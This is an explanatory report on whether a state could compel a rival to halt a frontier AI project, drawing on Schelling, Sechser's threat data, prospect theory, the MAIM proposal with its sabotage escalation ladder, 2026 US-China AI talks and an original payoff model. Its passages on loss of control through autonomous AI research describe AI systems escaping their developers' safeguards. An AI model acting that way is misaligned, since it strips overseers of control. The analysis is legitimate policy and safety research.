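# Compelling a rival to halt an advanced AI project already underway

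## Deterrence, compellence and a demand to stop an AI project

Compellence is the use of threats or limited force to make an adversary do, stop or undo something. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, coined the word in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence* as a counterpart to "deterrence", the use of threats to keep an adversary from starting something. He thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence.

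The distinction now bears on artificial intelligence. Some analysts worry that a state might build AI powerful enough to dominate other countries, or AI that nobody can control. One possible response is a halt demand, in which one state (the demander) threatens another (the rival) to make it end a project already under way. No state is publicly known to have issued one. The evidence on how a halt demand might go comes from older cases of coercion, from nuclear programmes that other states tried to stop, and, for AI itself, from argument, modelling and exercises.

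### Coercion and brute force

A state that wants something can sometimes take it. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book, Schelling called this brute force and distinguished it from coercion, which uses threats to influence an adversary's choice. Coercion depends on what the enemy wants and fears, while brute force depends on how strong the enemy is. Coercion works best when the coercer doesn't have to carry out the threat.

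Brute force can achieve only what needs no effort from the victim. In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, a fighter can knock a man out, but to make him walk to jail, the fighter needs a hold that hurts until the man walks. Such a hold works only if the man believes the pain will stop when he walks, and if walking to jail is less bad for him than the pain. If the two sides' interests are so opposed that no such bargain exists, coercion cannot work.

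The same act can be brute force or coercion, often depending on its purpose. Wrecking a rival's only large data centre so that the rival cannot finish a model is brute force, whereas an attacker that wrecks one of several and promises to spare the others if work stops is using coercion.

### Who moves first, and for how long

Deterrence and compellence are both forms of coercion. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, the chapter that introduces the term "compellence", that they differ in timing and initiative. A driver who parks across a road deters other drivers passively, because they decide whether to collide. A driver who wants a parked car out of the way has to drive at it, fast enough that he can no longer stop, yet early enough that the other driver has time to start the engine and leave.

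A compellent threat also has to last longer than a deterrent one, because the state making it often has to impose pain until the adversary complies. Starting is frequently the only way to show that it is serious. A deterrent threat is carried out only if the adversary acts, and is easy to maintain until then. In June 1945, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they withdrew, and they did. Truman could keep withholding supplies, but a state whose own pressure hurts it badly may run out of patience before its rival does. Deterrence lets a state threaten something out of all proportion to the offence, since it doesn't have to carry out a threat that works.

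Schelling also argued that a compellent demand needs a deadline and a credible assurance that a complying rival will not then face punishment, exploitation or a second demand. He added that such demands tend to leave unclear how much compliance is enough, and that complying looks like submission in a way that never having started does not.

Deterrence and compellence can each use either of two kinds of threat. Biddle's *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military practitioners, calls them denial and punishment. Against an AI project, denial means threatening to make the project itself fail, for example by sabotage. Punishment means threatening to harm the rival outside the project, for example through sanctions on unrelated trade, whether or not the project succeeds.

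Schelling wrote that a threat against something already under way has "some of the character of a compellent threat", above all in its timing and in who must take the initiative. Biddle adopts a definition from the political scientist Alexander Downes that counts a demand to stop such an activity as compellence outright. Her example is Suez in 1956, when President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel cease an operation they had begun. How hard the demand is to state depends on the activity. For spy flights or fishing inside a twelve-mile limit, "none at all" is clear enough. Support for an insurgency is harder to define because it has many parts and no agreed boundary, and much of it is out of sight.

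A dispute can also shift from deterrence to compellence. The United States warned the Soviet Union not to put missiles in Cuba, but the Soviet Union put them there anyway. The missiles could then stay in place unless Kennedy acted. He chose a naval blockade, which had some of the advantages of a deterrent. Once the American ships were in position, they could wait, and Moscow had about two days to decide whether its freighters would sail into the blockade. Schelling thought it was lucky that such an option existed. The blockade could not by itself remove the missiles already on the island.

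### What there is to stop

A frontier AI project, one that aims to build the most capable models of its day, has parts that respond very differently to an order to stop. The most visible are the data centres, with their chips, cooling equipment and heavy electricity supply. Leading developers spend the vast majority of their money on compute, the chips' combined processing power, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

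The staff devise algorithms, the methods by which a model learns from data. A training run applies those methods on the chips, often for weeks or months, to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The result is a set of files that developers copy to other chips, where the deployed systems answer questions, write software or do research.

Very little of this disappears when work stops. The training run ends and no longer draws power, but developers save the weights at intervals, so they can resume a halted run from the last saved copy. The buildings, grid connection and chips remain, and their owner can use them for other work or return them to the project. The staff keep their knowledge. Algorithms and weights are information, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others exist. Deployed systems keep running unless the demand covers them too, and if they are doing AI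 research, part of the project would continue even after every training run ended.

In these respects, an AI project is more like the insurgency than the spy flights. The side making the demand could name particular acts, such as ending a training run or powering down a site, but the rival might comply to the letter and continue elsewhere. It could instead demand a result, such as no model beyond a given level of ability. Schelling observed in other settings that whether someone has delivered a result is usually open to argument, and often clear only in retrospect. Cutting off the supply of new chips has the same limitation as the Cuban blockade, because it doesn't affect the chips a rival has already installed.

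### Why a state might fear a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two dangers, and a state might reasonably fear both at once. The first is that the project succeeds, and they distinguish two degrees of success. A state with what they call subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries while everyone's nuclear deterrent stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that disables a whole country's infrastructure. A state with a strategic monopoly could also nullify its rivals' nuclear deterrents, so their survival would depend on what it chose to do. AI might make this possible by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers that now survive by hiding, or by making missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

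The second danger is that the project's owner loses control of it. The central idea is intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Simple multiplication would make that the equivalent of a million researchers, but they rely on only a tenfold overall speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They judge that a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control, because present safeguards are unreliable and nobody can test the later stages without running that risk.

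*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. AGI is roughly AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. A state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth and weapons at a tolerable cost, and might sometimes fail. The study also allows that AGI's arrival may be neither a distinct event nor an observable one. This matters because fear of a decisive moment is much of what would make a government willing to risk demanding a halt.

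### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for acting on these fears is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished.

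Hendrycks and colleagues argue that other states will see their survival at stake whether the leading state keeps control of a very powerful AI or loses it, so those states will act. In their account, spying on AI developers and sabotaging their work are relatively easy, and defence is very hard. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders. Any single rival that finds a project intolerable can therefore disable it, and because states understand this about one another, would-be monopolists should hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a description of the current situation, which good policy can make more stable. Critics dispute how easy the sabotage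 would be and how governments would respond to it.

The means of sabotage form an escalation ladder, from least to most drastic:

1. Espionage against developers' devices, internal messages and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, quietly degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them, and deletion of code.
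4. Physical attacks on those data centres or power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, meaning large-scale attacks on many data centres or threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

The first four rungs are actions against the project itself, and the fifth adds threats of punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to prevent accidental escalation by making the rungs clear to each other in advance, improving their cyberattacks so that missiles are unnecessary, building data centres far from cities, and opening facilities to enough inspection that nobody bombs a site that only runs consumer services. They also mention jointly controlled off-switches.

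A threat like this needs a red line, and its proponents would draw it at intelligence recursion, which they say leads to both dangers. Ordinary AI services and research in which AI only assists people would be permitted, though others doubt that outsiders could tell when a project had crossed the line.

Hendrycks and colleagues call all this deterrence. The word fits when the threat is meant to prevent a recursion that nobody has begun. But they also write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, are already under way. Using the same threat to end one of those projects is compellence, because the rival has to change course and the side making the demand has to choose the moment and move first. They also suggest that states use the prospect of sabotage as leverage for inspections, which is compellence too,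 because the rival must actively let inspectors in.

Covert sabotage doesn't fit the definition of deterrence or compellence very well. If a rival mistakes sabotage for bad luck in training, the sabotage is brute force, because it has slowed the work without influencing anyone's decision. Hendrycks and colleagues count this confusion as an advantage, since training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack, but it is closer to a defect for a state that wants its rival to *decide* to stop.

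### Acquiesce, agree or coerce

Sabotage is only one option a government might consider if it has strong evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. One name for this situation is the rival AI deployment problem, and there are broadly three ways to respond.

A state can acquiesce to a rival's AI project. Great powers dislike acquiescing, but they sometimes do. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the atomic bomb, or later the hydrogen bomb.

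A state can seek an agreement with its rival before the AI is deployed, covering safety tests and what the AI may be used for. The obstacle is a lack of trust. Each side would want to check the other's compute, and perhaps its researchers and training data, but it is unclear whether these checks would be good enough.

A state can also coerce its rival through sanctions, clandestine operations or the threat of military strikes. Much of the appeal of coercion is that it requires no one's consent. But if a measure meant only to delay the project fails, the next may be harsher, and the two states could end up in a war that neither planned.

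A halt demand belongs to the third response, but it also depends on the second. If the rival gives in, both states need terms, a way to check them and some reason to think they will last, which is most of what a negotiated agreement would have required. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a treaty, in turn, would not hold without the threat of force behind it. They regard a voluntary moratorium as unworkable because militaries want exactly the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work.

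By August 2026 CNAS, a mainstream think tank, had urged American policymakers to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommended preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first, and opening diplomatic channels in which AGI is on the agenda. These are contingency plans, and CNAS describes its analysis as informed speculation about a world where AGI is imminent or already exists. CNAS is also unsure whether China is set on building AGI. It finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. A government that misjudged its rival's aims would be demanding an end to a project that the rival did not believe it was pursuing.

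### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to have such a dispute, have begun to talk about AI. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel. A first dialogue followed in September as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two sides agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

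The dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development, according to the ChinaTechNews story *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to another ChinaTechNews story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same story reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

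According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The promise covers how armed forces use AI and does not restrict what AI either country builds. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reported from the summit that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

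In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. This is the most direct publicly visible pressure on China's AI projects, but it is not a demand to halt them. Schelling counted denying access among the things a country can do by force alone, and chip controls work that way because they limit what China can build without requiring any decision from Beijing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

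## Is compellence really harder than deterrence?

Most scholars of coercion accept Schelling's claim that compellence is usually harder than deterrence, but few have tested it. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) searched political science journals from 1960 to 2006 and found 152 security studies articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, but only four with "compellence" or "compellent". The claim rests mostly on arguments about what a compelled state must do that a deterred state need not, and each argument fits some disputes better than others.

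### Why complying might be harder than refraining

A deterred state can do nothing, but a compelled state often has to act in front of its allies, enemies and citizens. The political scientist Robert Art argues that compellence therefore provokes stronger emotions in the target, through the pain and humiliation it inflicts. Pressure can even make compliance harder. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that bombing North Vietnam could make its government more eager to cut its support for the guerrillas in the South, but also made it more damaging to be seen doing so.

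Compliance is less humiliating when outsiders can't see it or don't know what the demand was. In 1965, the American press criticised President Johnson for not making clear what he wanted from North Vietnam. Schelling replied that a vague or private demand may be less embarrassing to meet. An AI developer can end a training run without any visible change outside the building, which might make halting one less humiliating than shipping missiles home from Cuba, but also makes the halt harder to prove.

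A deterred state can also say that it never meant to act. Nobody can be sure that NATO kept the Soviet Union out of Western Europe, since Moscow always denied planning to invade. Moscow could not plausibly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. But a deterred state loses this excuse once it has committed itself to acting. In 1950, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. American forces had not yet crossed, but Washington had already approved the crossing, so heeding him would have meant reversing a decision. A compelled state sometimes has an excuse too. Schelling imagined the water supply at the American base in Guantanamo drying up naturally, which would have let the Americans leave without seeming to submit to Castro. A government halting an AI project could blame a technical failure or the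 cost, provided the demand had stayed secret.

Complying with a compellent threat usually means giving up something the target already has. Sechser cites the political scientist Barry Posen's argument that this invites further predation, whereas yielding to a deterrent threat does not. A state that hands over a province may be less able to resist the next demand, but staying behind its own border leaves it no weaker. This matters less when the possession is a burden. Schelling thought almost everyone in America would have been relieved in the late 1950s if Quemoy, an island that Chiang Kai-shek's forces held just off mainland China, had sunk into the sea. Yet a threat can make even a possession of little value hard to surrender. Secretary of State Dulles used to say that the United States could not accept evacuating Quemoy under duress.

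The side making a demand has to start the pressure and keep it up, which is hardest when compliance takes longer than the pressure can last. Schelling's example is a six-week bombing campaign that is to end when the enemy has been quiet for six months. But deterrence can also demand effort. The garrison in West Berlin had to stay there year after year, and a defender whose threat nobody believes may have to start fighting to show it was serious. Some compellent pressure also takes fairly little effort. A landlord who wants a tenant out can turn off the water and electricity and wait, which is less likely to start a fight than carrying out the furniture.

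Finally, compellent demands are often vaguer than deterrent ones, but there are exceptions on both sides. In the Cuban crisis, Washington knew what it wanted Moscow to do, Moscow was able to do it, and both had a fair idea of how long it would take. American policy on Quemoy was meant to deter, but its red line was unclear because the promise to defend the island depended on whether an attack was a prelude to an invasion of Formosa (Taiwan). The proposed red line at intelligence recursion, also meant to deter, may be just as unclear.

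The choice of threat can make a demand clearer. Schelling considered how the Soviet Union might have tried to stop an American airline from flying to Berlin. Harassing its planes in the Berlin air corridor would have shown what the dispute was about and what would end it. Harassing them on polar routes would have left the airline wondering what else Moscow wanted. By the same logic, a threat to an AI project's data centres makes the demand clearer than a threat to the rival's shipping. But a clearer demand also makes it more obvious when the rival has given in.

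### Loss aversion

Some scholars trace the difference to psychology. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, people compare final outcomes and choose the option with the highest average value to them. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a rival, prospect theory. As Zamir (2012) summarises it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss normally weighs more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Schaub (2004), in *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory*, argues that expected utility theory contradicts the conventional view that deterrence takes less coercive effort. Under that theory, a threat big enough to prevent an action should also be enough to stop it, unless something else about the two situations differs, and loss aversion could be that difference.

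Suppose a rival values a project at 100 units, feels losses twice as strongly as gains, and is certain to be punished for defiance. Before the project exists, going ahead brings a gain of 100 and a punishment that feels twice its actual size, so any punishment above 50 will deter the rival. Once the rival has the project, giving it up feels like a loss of 200. The punishment still counts double, so it must exceed 100 to make the rival stop. Without loss aversion, the threshold would be 100 in both cases. Stopping the project therefore takes twice the threat that preventing it would have taken, but only because loss aversion makes deterrence easier, not because it makes compellence harder.

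Uncertainty about whether a threat will be carried out makes compellence even harder relative to deterrence. According to prospect theory, people will often gamble to avoid a sure loss. Complying with a compellent demand is a sure loss, so a government may be tempted to refuse in the hope that the threat is a bluff. A deterred government faces no sure loss, because it can keep what it has by not acting.

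All of this depends on how the rival frames its choice. The calculation above assumes that the rival weighs the project and the punishment separately. A government that considered only the net result would have the same threshold of 100 in both cases. The reference point can move, too. A government that has announced a project, budgeted for it and promised its benefits may already think of the project as its own, and not starting would then feel like a loss. The demander may also be trying to avoid a loss if it believes the rival's project is taking away its security, and loss aversion would then make both sides more willing to run risks. (Attachment to money already spent is a different matter, since loss aversion concerns what the rival would be giving up now.)

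Prospect theory describes individuals, and Schelling warned against treating a government as an individual. Coercing a government may require power to shift among its factions as well as minds to change. Schelling noted that when Japan surrendered in 1945, changes in who had authority mattered as much as changes in attitude. The people most frightened by a threat may not be the people in charge, and a leader whose career depends on a project could have more to lose from halting it than the country does.

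### What happened to 210 threats

Sechser assembled the main dataset of compellent threats. To count, a threat had to be an explicit demand by one state that another make a material change to the status quo, backed by the prospect of military force. The sender did not have to be sincere or set a deadline, and few senders set an explicit one. Sechser left out threats made during wars, threats to rebels and terrorists, and demands to reverse policies that had not yet taken effect, such as Zhou's 1950 warning.

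Sechser found 210 such threats between the end of the First World War and 2001. The target complied in full with 87 of them, or 41.4%. A threat counts as a failure if the target complied only in part, or if the sender went on to achieve its demand by force. The 1990 demand that Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait is therefore a failed compellent threat, even though the United States and its allies later drove his army out.

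| Threats in Sechser's dataset | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Sender had the higher military spending | 163 | 36.2% |
| Sender had the lower military spending | 47 | 59.6% |
| Sender had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| Sender had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Sender mobilised or staged a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No mobilisation or show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

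For comparison, Sechser cites two studies of extended deterrence, meaning threats to protect a third country. Paul Huth found in 1988 that such threats worked about 59% of the time, and Vesna Danilovic found in 2002 that they worked 50% of the time among great powers. Both figures are higher than 41.4%, which fits Schelling's claim, but Sechser calls the conclusion tentative. The gap also depends on how scholars classify outcomes. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which presents a dataset for 1895 to 1985, treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. Counting every compromise as a failure for one kind of threat but not the other would create a gap by itself.

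An earlier comparison, published by Petersen in 1986, also found that deterrent threats were more likely to succeed than compellent ones. Sechser thinks it understated how often compellence succeeds. Petersen counted every war between states as a failed compellent threat, though many wars begin without a demand, as the surprise attack on Israel did in 1973. Petersen also counted faits accomplis, in which a state changes the situation and leaves others to accept it or respond, as compellent threats. The Soviet Union was therefore counted as making a compellent threat in the Cuban crisis, although it planned to finish the missile sites before anyone noticed.

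In Sechser's table, compellent threats accompanied by a show of force succeeded four times as often as those without one, which supports Schelling's view that words alone seldom compel. Some of that difference may arise because states mobilise only when they care most about the outcome. More surprisingly, stronger states did worse, whether Sechser measured strength by military spending or by nuclear weapons. Sechser argues that giving in to a powerful state is more dangerous for a target's reputation, so the target has more reason to stand firm. Alternatively, weak states may make demands only when they have some unusual advantage that isn't reflected in spending figures.

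Later scholars have judged nuclear threats somewhat more effective. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. They say nuclear compellence is uncommon, but that it mostly succeeded under the conditions their theory predicts.

US experience suggests the same. *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), edited by Art and Patrick Cronin, is the main collection of case studies. Its publisher, the U.S. Institute of Peace, defines coercive diplomacy as the threat or limited use of military force to change the behaviour of a state or group, and counts eight American attempts between the end of the Cold War and the book's publication. This definition is broader than Sechser's because it includes groups other than states and doesn't require an explicit demand. The case studies can show why a particular threat worked or failed,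 but the book has no matching set of deterrent threats, so it cannot show that deterrence would have done better. In a later review essay, Sechser observed that powerful states, especially the United States, have a surprisingly poor record in coercive diplomacy. Iran, North Korea and China were among the targets in the year the essay appeared, and none had yet given way.

It is unclear how well this applies to a halt demand. Sechser's rules would include a demand to end a running AI project if it were backed by a threat of military force, but not if it were backed by a threat of sanctions or, probably, of covert sabotage. The dataset also has few cases comparable to a demand between the United States and China. Sechser counted each pairing of a threatening state with its target separately, and both states were major powers in only 20 of the 242 pairs.

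### Why the success rates cannot be compared

Deterrence works best when attacking is so obviously a bad idea that a state never considers it, and these cases do not appear in any list of crises. The studies by Huth and Danilovic begin only once an attack on the third country is a real possibility, so they leave out every state that an alliance or a garrison had already discouraged.

Recorded deterrence successes may also include cases in which nobody meant to attack. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein made this criticism of earlier deterrence data by Huth and Bruce Russett, arguing that many of the threats had answered ambiguous or non-existent challenges. Compellence successes are easier to identify, because if a target changes course after a threat, the threat probably had something to do with it. Sechser knew of no case in the dataset in which the target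 had already intended to give up what the sender demanded.

A deeper problem is that states choose which disputes to enter. Political scientist James Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) uses a game-theoretic model to challenge the belief that threats work better the more the balance of power or interests favours the threatening state. His *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) shows that once a challenge has been made, deterrent threats tend to fail in the cases where they are most credible.

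This seemingly paradoxical result can be explained by which states choose to make a challenge. If a defender has an obvious interest in protecting an ally, only determined states challenge it, and they are unlikely to back down in response to a threat they already expected. If the defender's interest looks weak, less determined states also make challenges, and an unexpectedly firm threat may persuade them to back down. A researcher who looked only at crises would therefore find strong alliances associated with failed threats, even though those alliances had prevented most of the challenges.

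The same sorting can make compellence look harder than it is. In a hypothetical case, 100 states want to build something, and each will accept a different maximum penalty for it, from 1 unit to 100. A powerful rival threatens them all in advance with a penalty of 80. Eighty of them refrain, and the other 20 go ahead. Repeating the same threat will stop none of those 20, and raising the penalty to 88 will stop eight. A researcher would record a success rate of 40% for the tougher threat and might conclude that stopping a project is much harder than preventing one. Yet each state in this example would give up its project at the same penalty before or after starting. The success rate is lower because the second threat is aimed only at the states willing to accept the highest penalties.

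Selection can also make compellence look easier than it is, because a state chooses the target of its demand and has good reason to pick one it expects to yield. In 85% of Sechser's pairs the target was a minor power. On the other hand, the dataset probably misses secret successes, since more than 90% of its cases appeared in the news at the time, and a private ultimatum that a government quietly obeyed would be hard to find. These biases don't obviously cancel out, and nobody knows which is largest.

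Sechser, Huth and Danilovic all worked from historical cases, in which threats are not assigned at random. An experiment would deal with the selection problem by presenting everyone with the same threat and stakes, and randomly varying only whether they already held the disputed thing or were about to take it. Even a clear result might not carry over from individuals with small stakes to governments with very large ones.

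### What is left of the asymmetry

Robert Powell, a political scientist who built formal models of nuclear crises, remarked that the distinction between deterrence and compellence is conceptually elusive. The distinction depends on what the status quo is, and the two sides may disagree about that. Washington saw its threats against China in the 1950s as deterrence in defence of Taiwan. Lebow and Stein argued that from Beijing's point of view the threats were compellent, because they were meant to make China accept an unnatural division of the country.

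Sechser settles such disputes by looking only at material facts. A threat meant to change the situation on the ground is compellent, and one meant to preserve it is deterrent, however recently that situation arose. In 1996, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed island and warning each other to drop their claims. Sechser classes these warnings as deterrence because the other side could comply by doing nothing. This rule allows researchers to count cases consistently, but a government can't use it to predict how its rival will see the situation. A state that has just begun an AI project may feel that it is merely defending what it has, while the state demanding a halt feels the same about its own security.

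The label "compellent" is a weak guide to whether a demand will succeed. The success rates tend to support Schelling's view that compellence is harder, but selection effects alone could explain the gap, or could equally be making it look smaller than it is. It is more useful to look at what makes a particular demand hard to meet than at average success rates. A demand is likely to be hard to meet if compliance would be public and unmistakable, if it would require the target to give up something it values, and if nobody can say how much compliance would be enough. Deterrent threats can share some of these difficulties, and a well-designed compellent threat can avoid some of them.

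Selection also affects what the demander can infer from a rival's decision to start a project. If the rival started despite a clear and believable warning, its decision is evidence of determination, and repeating the warning will probably achieve little. A decision to start without such a warning reveals much less about how the rival would respond to a threat. No such warning about an AI project is publicly known, so the existence of a project today is poor evidence that its owner would refuse to stop.

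## What a rival weighs when it is told to stop

According to Slantchev's *Military Threats*, a coercive threat has to persuade the opponent that force is likely enough to follow a refusal. It also has to make fighting unpleasant enough, compared with the concession demanded, that conceding looks better. A government that believes a threat to sabotage its AI project may still refuse to stop, because it would rather face sabotage than give up the project.

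### The objection to threats of denial

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, appeared soon after the MAIM proposal. It argues that halting would leave a rival essentially as badly off as being sabotaged, since it loses its AI programme either way. A rival that ignores the threat might escape the sabotage or recover from it, so even a credible threat may give it little reason to stop.

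A rival loses somewhat less by halting than by being attacked. It saves whatever it would have spent on the rest of the project, and it keeps its data centres and chips, which a missile strike could destroy along with the project. The objection is therefore strongest against covert sabotage that ruins a training run and leaves everything else intact, and weaker against the higher rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder.

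In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Mueller discussed how a state could protect its AI projects by making attacks on them likely to fail. He noted that this deters attackers only if they have something substantial to lose by trying. By the same reasoning, if the last stage of a project takes few resources, a developer that is close to finishing may as well attempt it, even against poor odds.

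Hendrycks answered the RAND commentary with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suppose for the sake of argument that a rival is determined to build superintelligence whatever the cost. They say that threats would still be useful in three ways:

- **Slowing the project.** The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, which leaves less for research.
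- **Changing its methods.** If the threats are tied to especially dangerous techniques, such as intelligence recursion, the rival may choose safer ones.
- **Revealing intent.** A rival that fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate, despite mounting pressure, has shown that it is belligerent, which would help to justify harsher measures.

They also doubt that any real state would press on at all costs if it expected such a response.

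Most of this reply supports the claim that threats are useful, which is easier to defend than the claim that they would make a rival stop. A delay could be very valuable to the side making the demand if it needs time to catch up or negotiate. The argument about intent is weaker, because a state that fears sabotage has good reason to fortify its data centres even if it has no plans to dominate anyone. The "harsher measures" would go beyond denial, so proposing them partly concedes that denial alone may not be enough.

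The American chip restrictions of November 2026 show that pressure can slow and redirect AI work without ending it. They have disrupted Chinese start-ups, and the developer Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Another developer, Moonshot AI, warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. That would probably slow its work for now, but it would also make Tencent less vulnerable to future American restrictions.

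### A simple model of the choice

The small model below makes the objection more precise. It is original to this report, and its numbers are invented. In a published RAND model of the AGI race, states face a similar trade-off when deciding whether to accelerate, weighing the perceived advantage of being first against the perceived risks. The model below covers only when a rival would obey a demand to halt.

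The rival can refuse and carry on, or halt while the demander continues its own AI work. Its choice depends on the following quantities, all measured in the same units except for the two probabilities:

- **V** is the value to the rival of finishing the project.
- **A** is the harm it suffers if it falls behind the demander.
- **p** is its chance of finishing despite the threatened action.
- **C** is the remaining cost, meaning what the project still has to spend.
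- **q** is the chance that the demander punishes a refusal, and **L** is the loss this would inflict, so **qL** is the expected punishment.
- **R** is any reward for complying.

If the rival refuses, it gains V with probability p and suffers A with probability 1 − p. It also pays C and expects a punishment of qL. On average, refusing is therefore worth pV − (1 − p)A − C − qL. If it complies, it receives R but certainly falls behind, which is worth R − A. Complying is at least as good as refusing when

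R + C + qL ≥ p(V + A).

The left-hand side is what the rival gains or saves by halting. The right-hand side is what it gives up, which is its chance of winning the prize and of avoiding second place.

A threat of denial works by lowering p, the project's chance of success. If the demander offers no reward and threatens no punishment, only C, the money that halting would save, remains on the left. This is the RAND objection in another form. Suppose V is 100 and A is 50. A project with 40 still to spend is worth halting only if its chance of success has fallen to about 27%. With only 5 still to spend, the chance has to fall to about 3%, which means that sabotage and everything else that might go wrong would together have to be about 97% certain to stop the project.

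*Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would probably only delay a rival's project, and that delay is a weak threat against a state that believes its survival is at stake. MIRI concludes that the threat would probably have to include wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

The model shows how much punishment or reward might be necessary. Suppose an early project has a 40% chance of finishing despite the sabotage, and 40 still to spend. The right-hand side is 0.4 × 150, or 60. Stopping saves the rival 40, so the reward and expected punishment together must come to 20. For a late project with a 70% chance of finishing and only 5 still to spend, they must come to 100. If there is no reward, and the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the demander will carry out its threat, the punishment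 for the late project would have to be 200, twice the project's value.

The requirement rises by 80 between the early and late stages, 45 from the better chance of finishing and 35 from the lower remaining cost. A demander that waits until it is sure a project is dangerous may therefore have a much harder time getting the rival to stop.

Attempts to protect the project can have a similar effect. Suppose the late project's owner could spend 20 on defences that would raise the project's chance of finishing to 80%. Before the owner pays for them, the demander needs 95 to get it to halt, slightly less than before, because halting would also save the cost of the defences. Once the defences are in place, the demander needs 115. An early threat that fails to stop the rival but prompts it to fortify its sites could therefore leave the demander worse off when it tries again.

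### If the demander halts too

So far, complying has meant falling behind. The demander could instead offer to halt its own project if the rival does the same, and to carry on if the rival refuses. Complying then no longer brings the harm A, and the condition becomes

R + C + qL ≥ pV − (1 − p)A.

With the same numbers, the early project's owner would halt without any threat or reward, because carrying on would bring an average gain of only 10 before costs of 40. It would take a threat or reward worth 50, instead of 100, to make the late project's owner halt.

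The offer lowers the requirement by exactly A, whatever the project's stage. It can therefore lower the requirement as much as a punishment from which the rival expects a loss of 50, without harming anyone outside the two projects. But the demander has to give up its own project, which it may value just as highly, and the rival has to believe that it will. If the late project's owner sees only an even chance that the demander will stop, the offer is worth 25 and the requirement is 75.

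The table shows the reward and expected punishment needed under different beliefs. Zero means that the rival would halt unprompted.

| Project and the rival's beliefs | Only the rival halts | Both halt |
|---|---|---|
| Early project (p = 0.4, C = 40, V = 100, A = 50) | 20 | 0 |
| Late project (p = 0.7, C = 5, V = 100, A = 50) | 100 | 50 |
| Late project, falling behind is disastrous (A = 100) | 135 | 35 |
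| Late project, falling behind matters little (A = 10) | 72 | 62 |
| Late project, finishing is dangerous (V = 10) | 37 | 0 |

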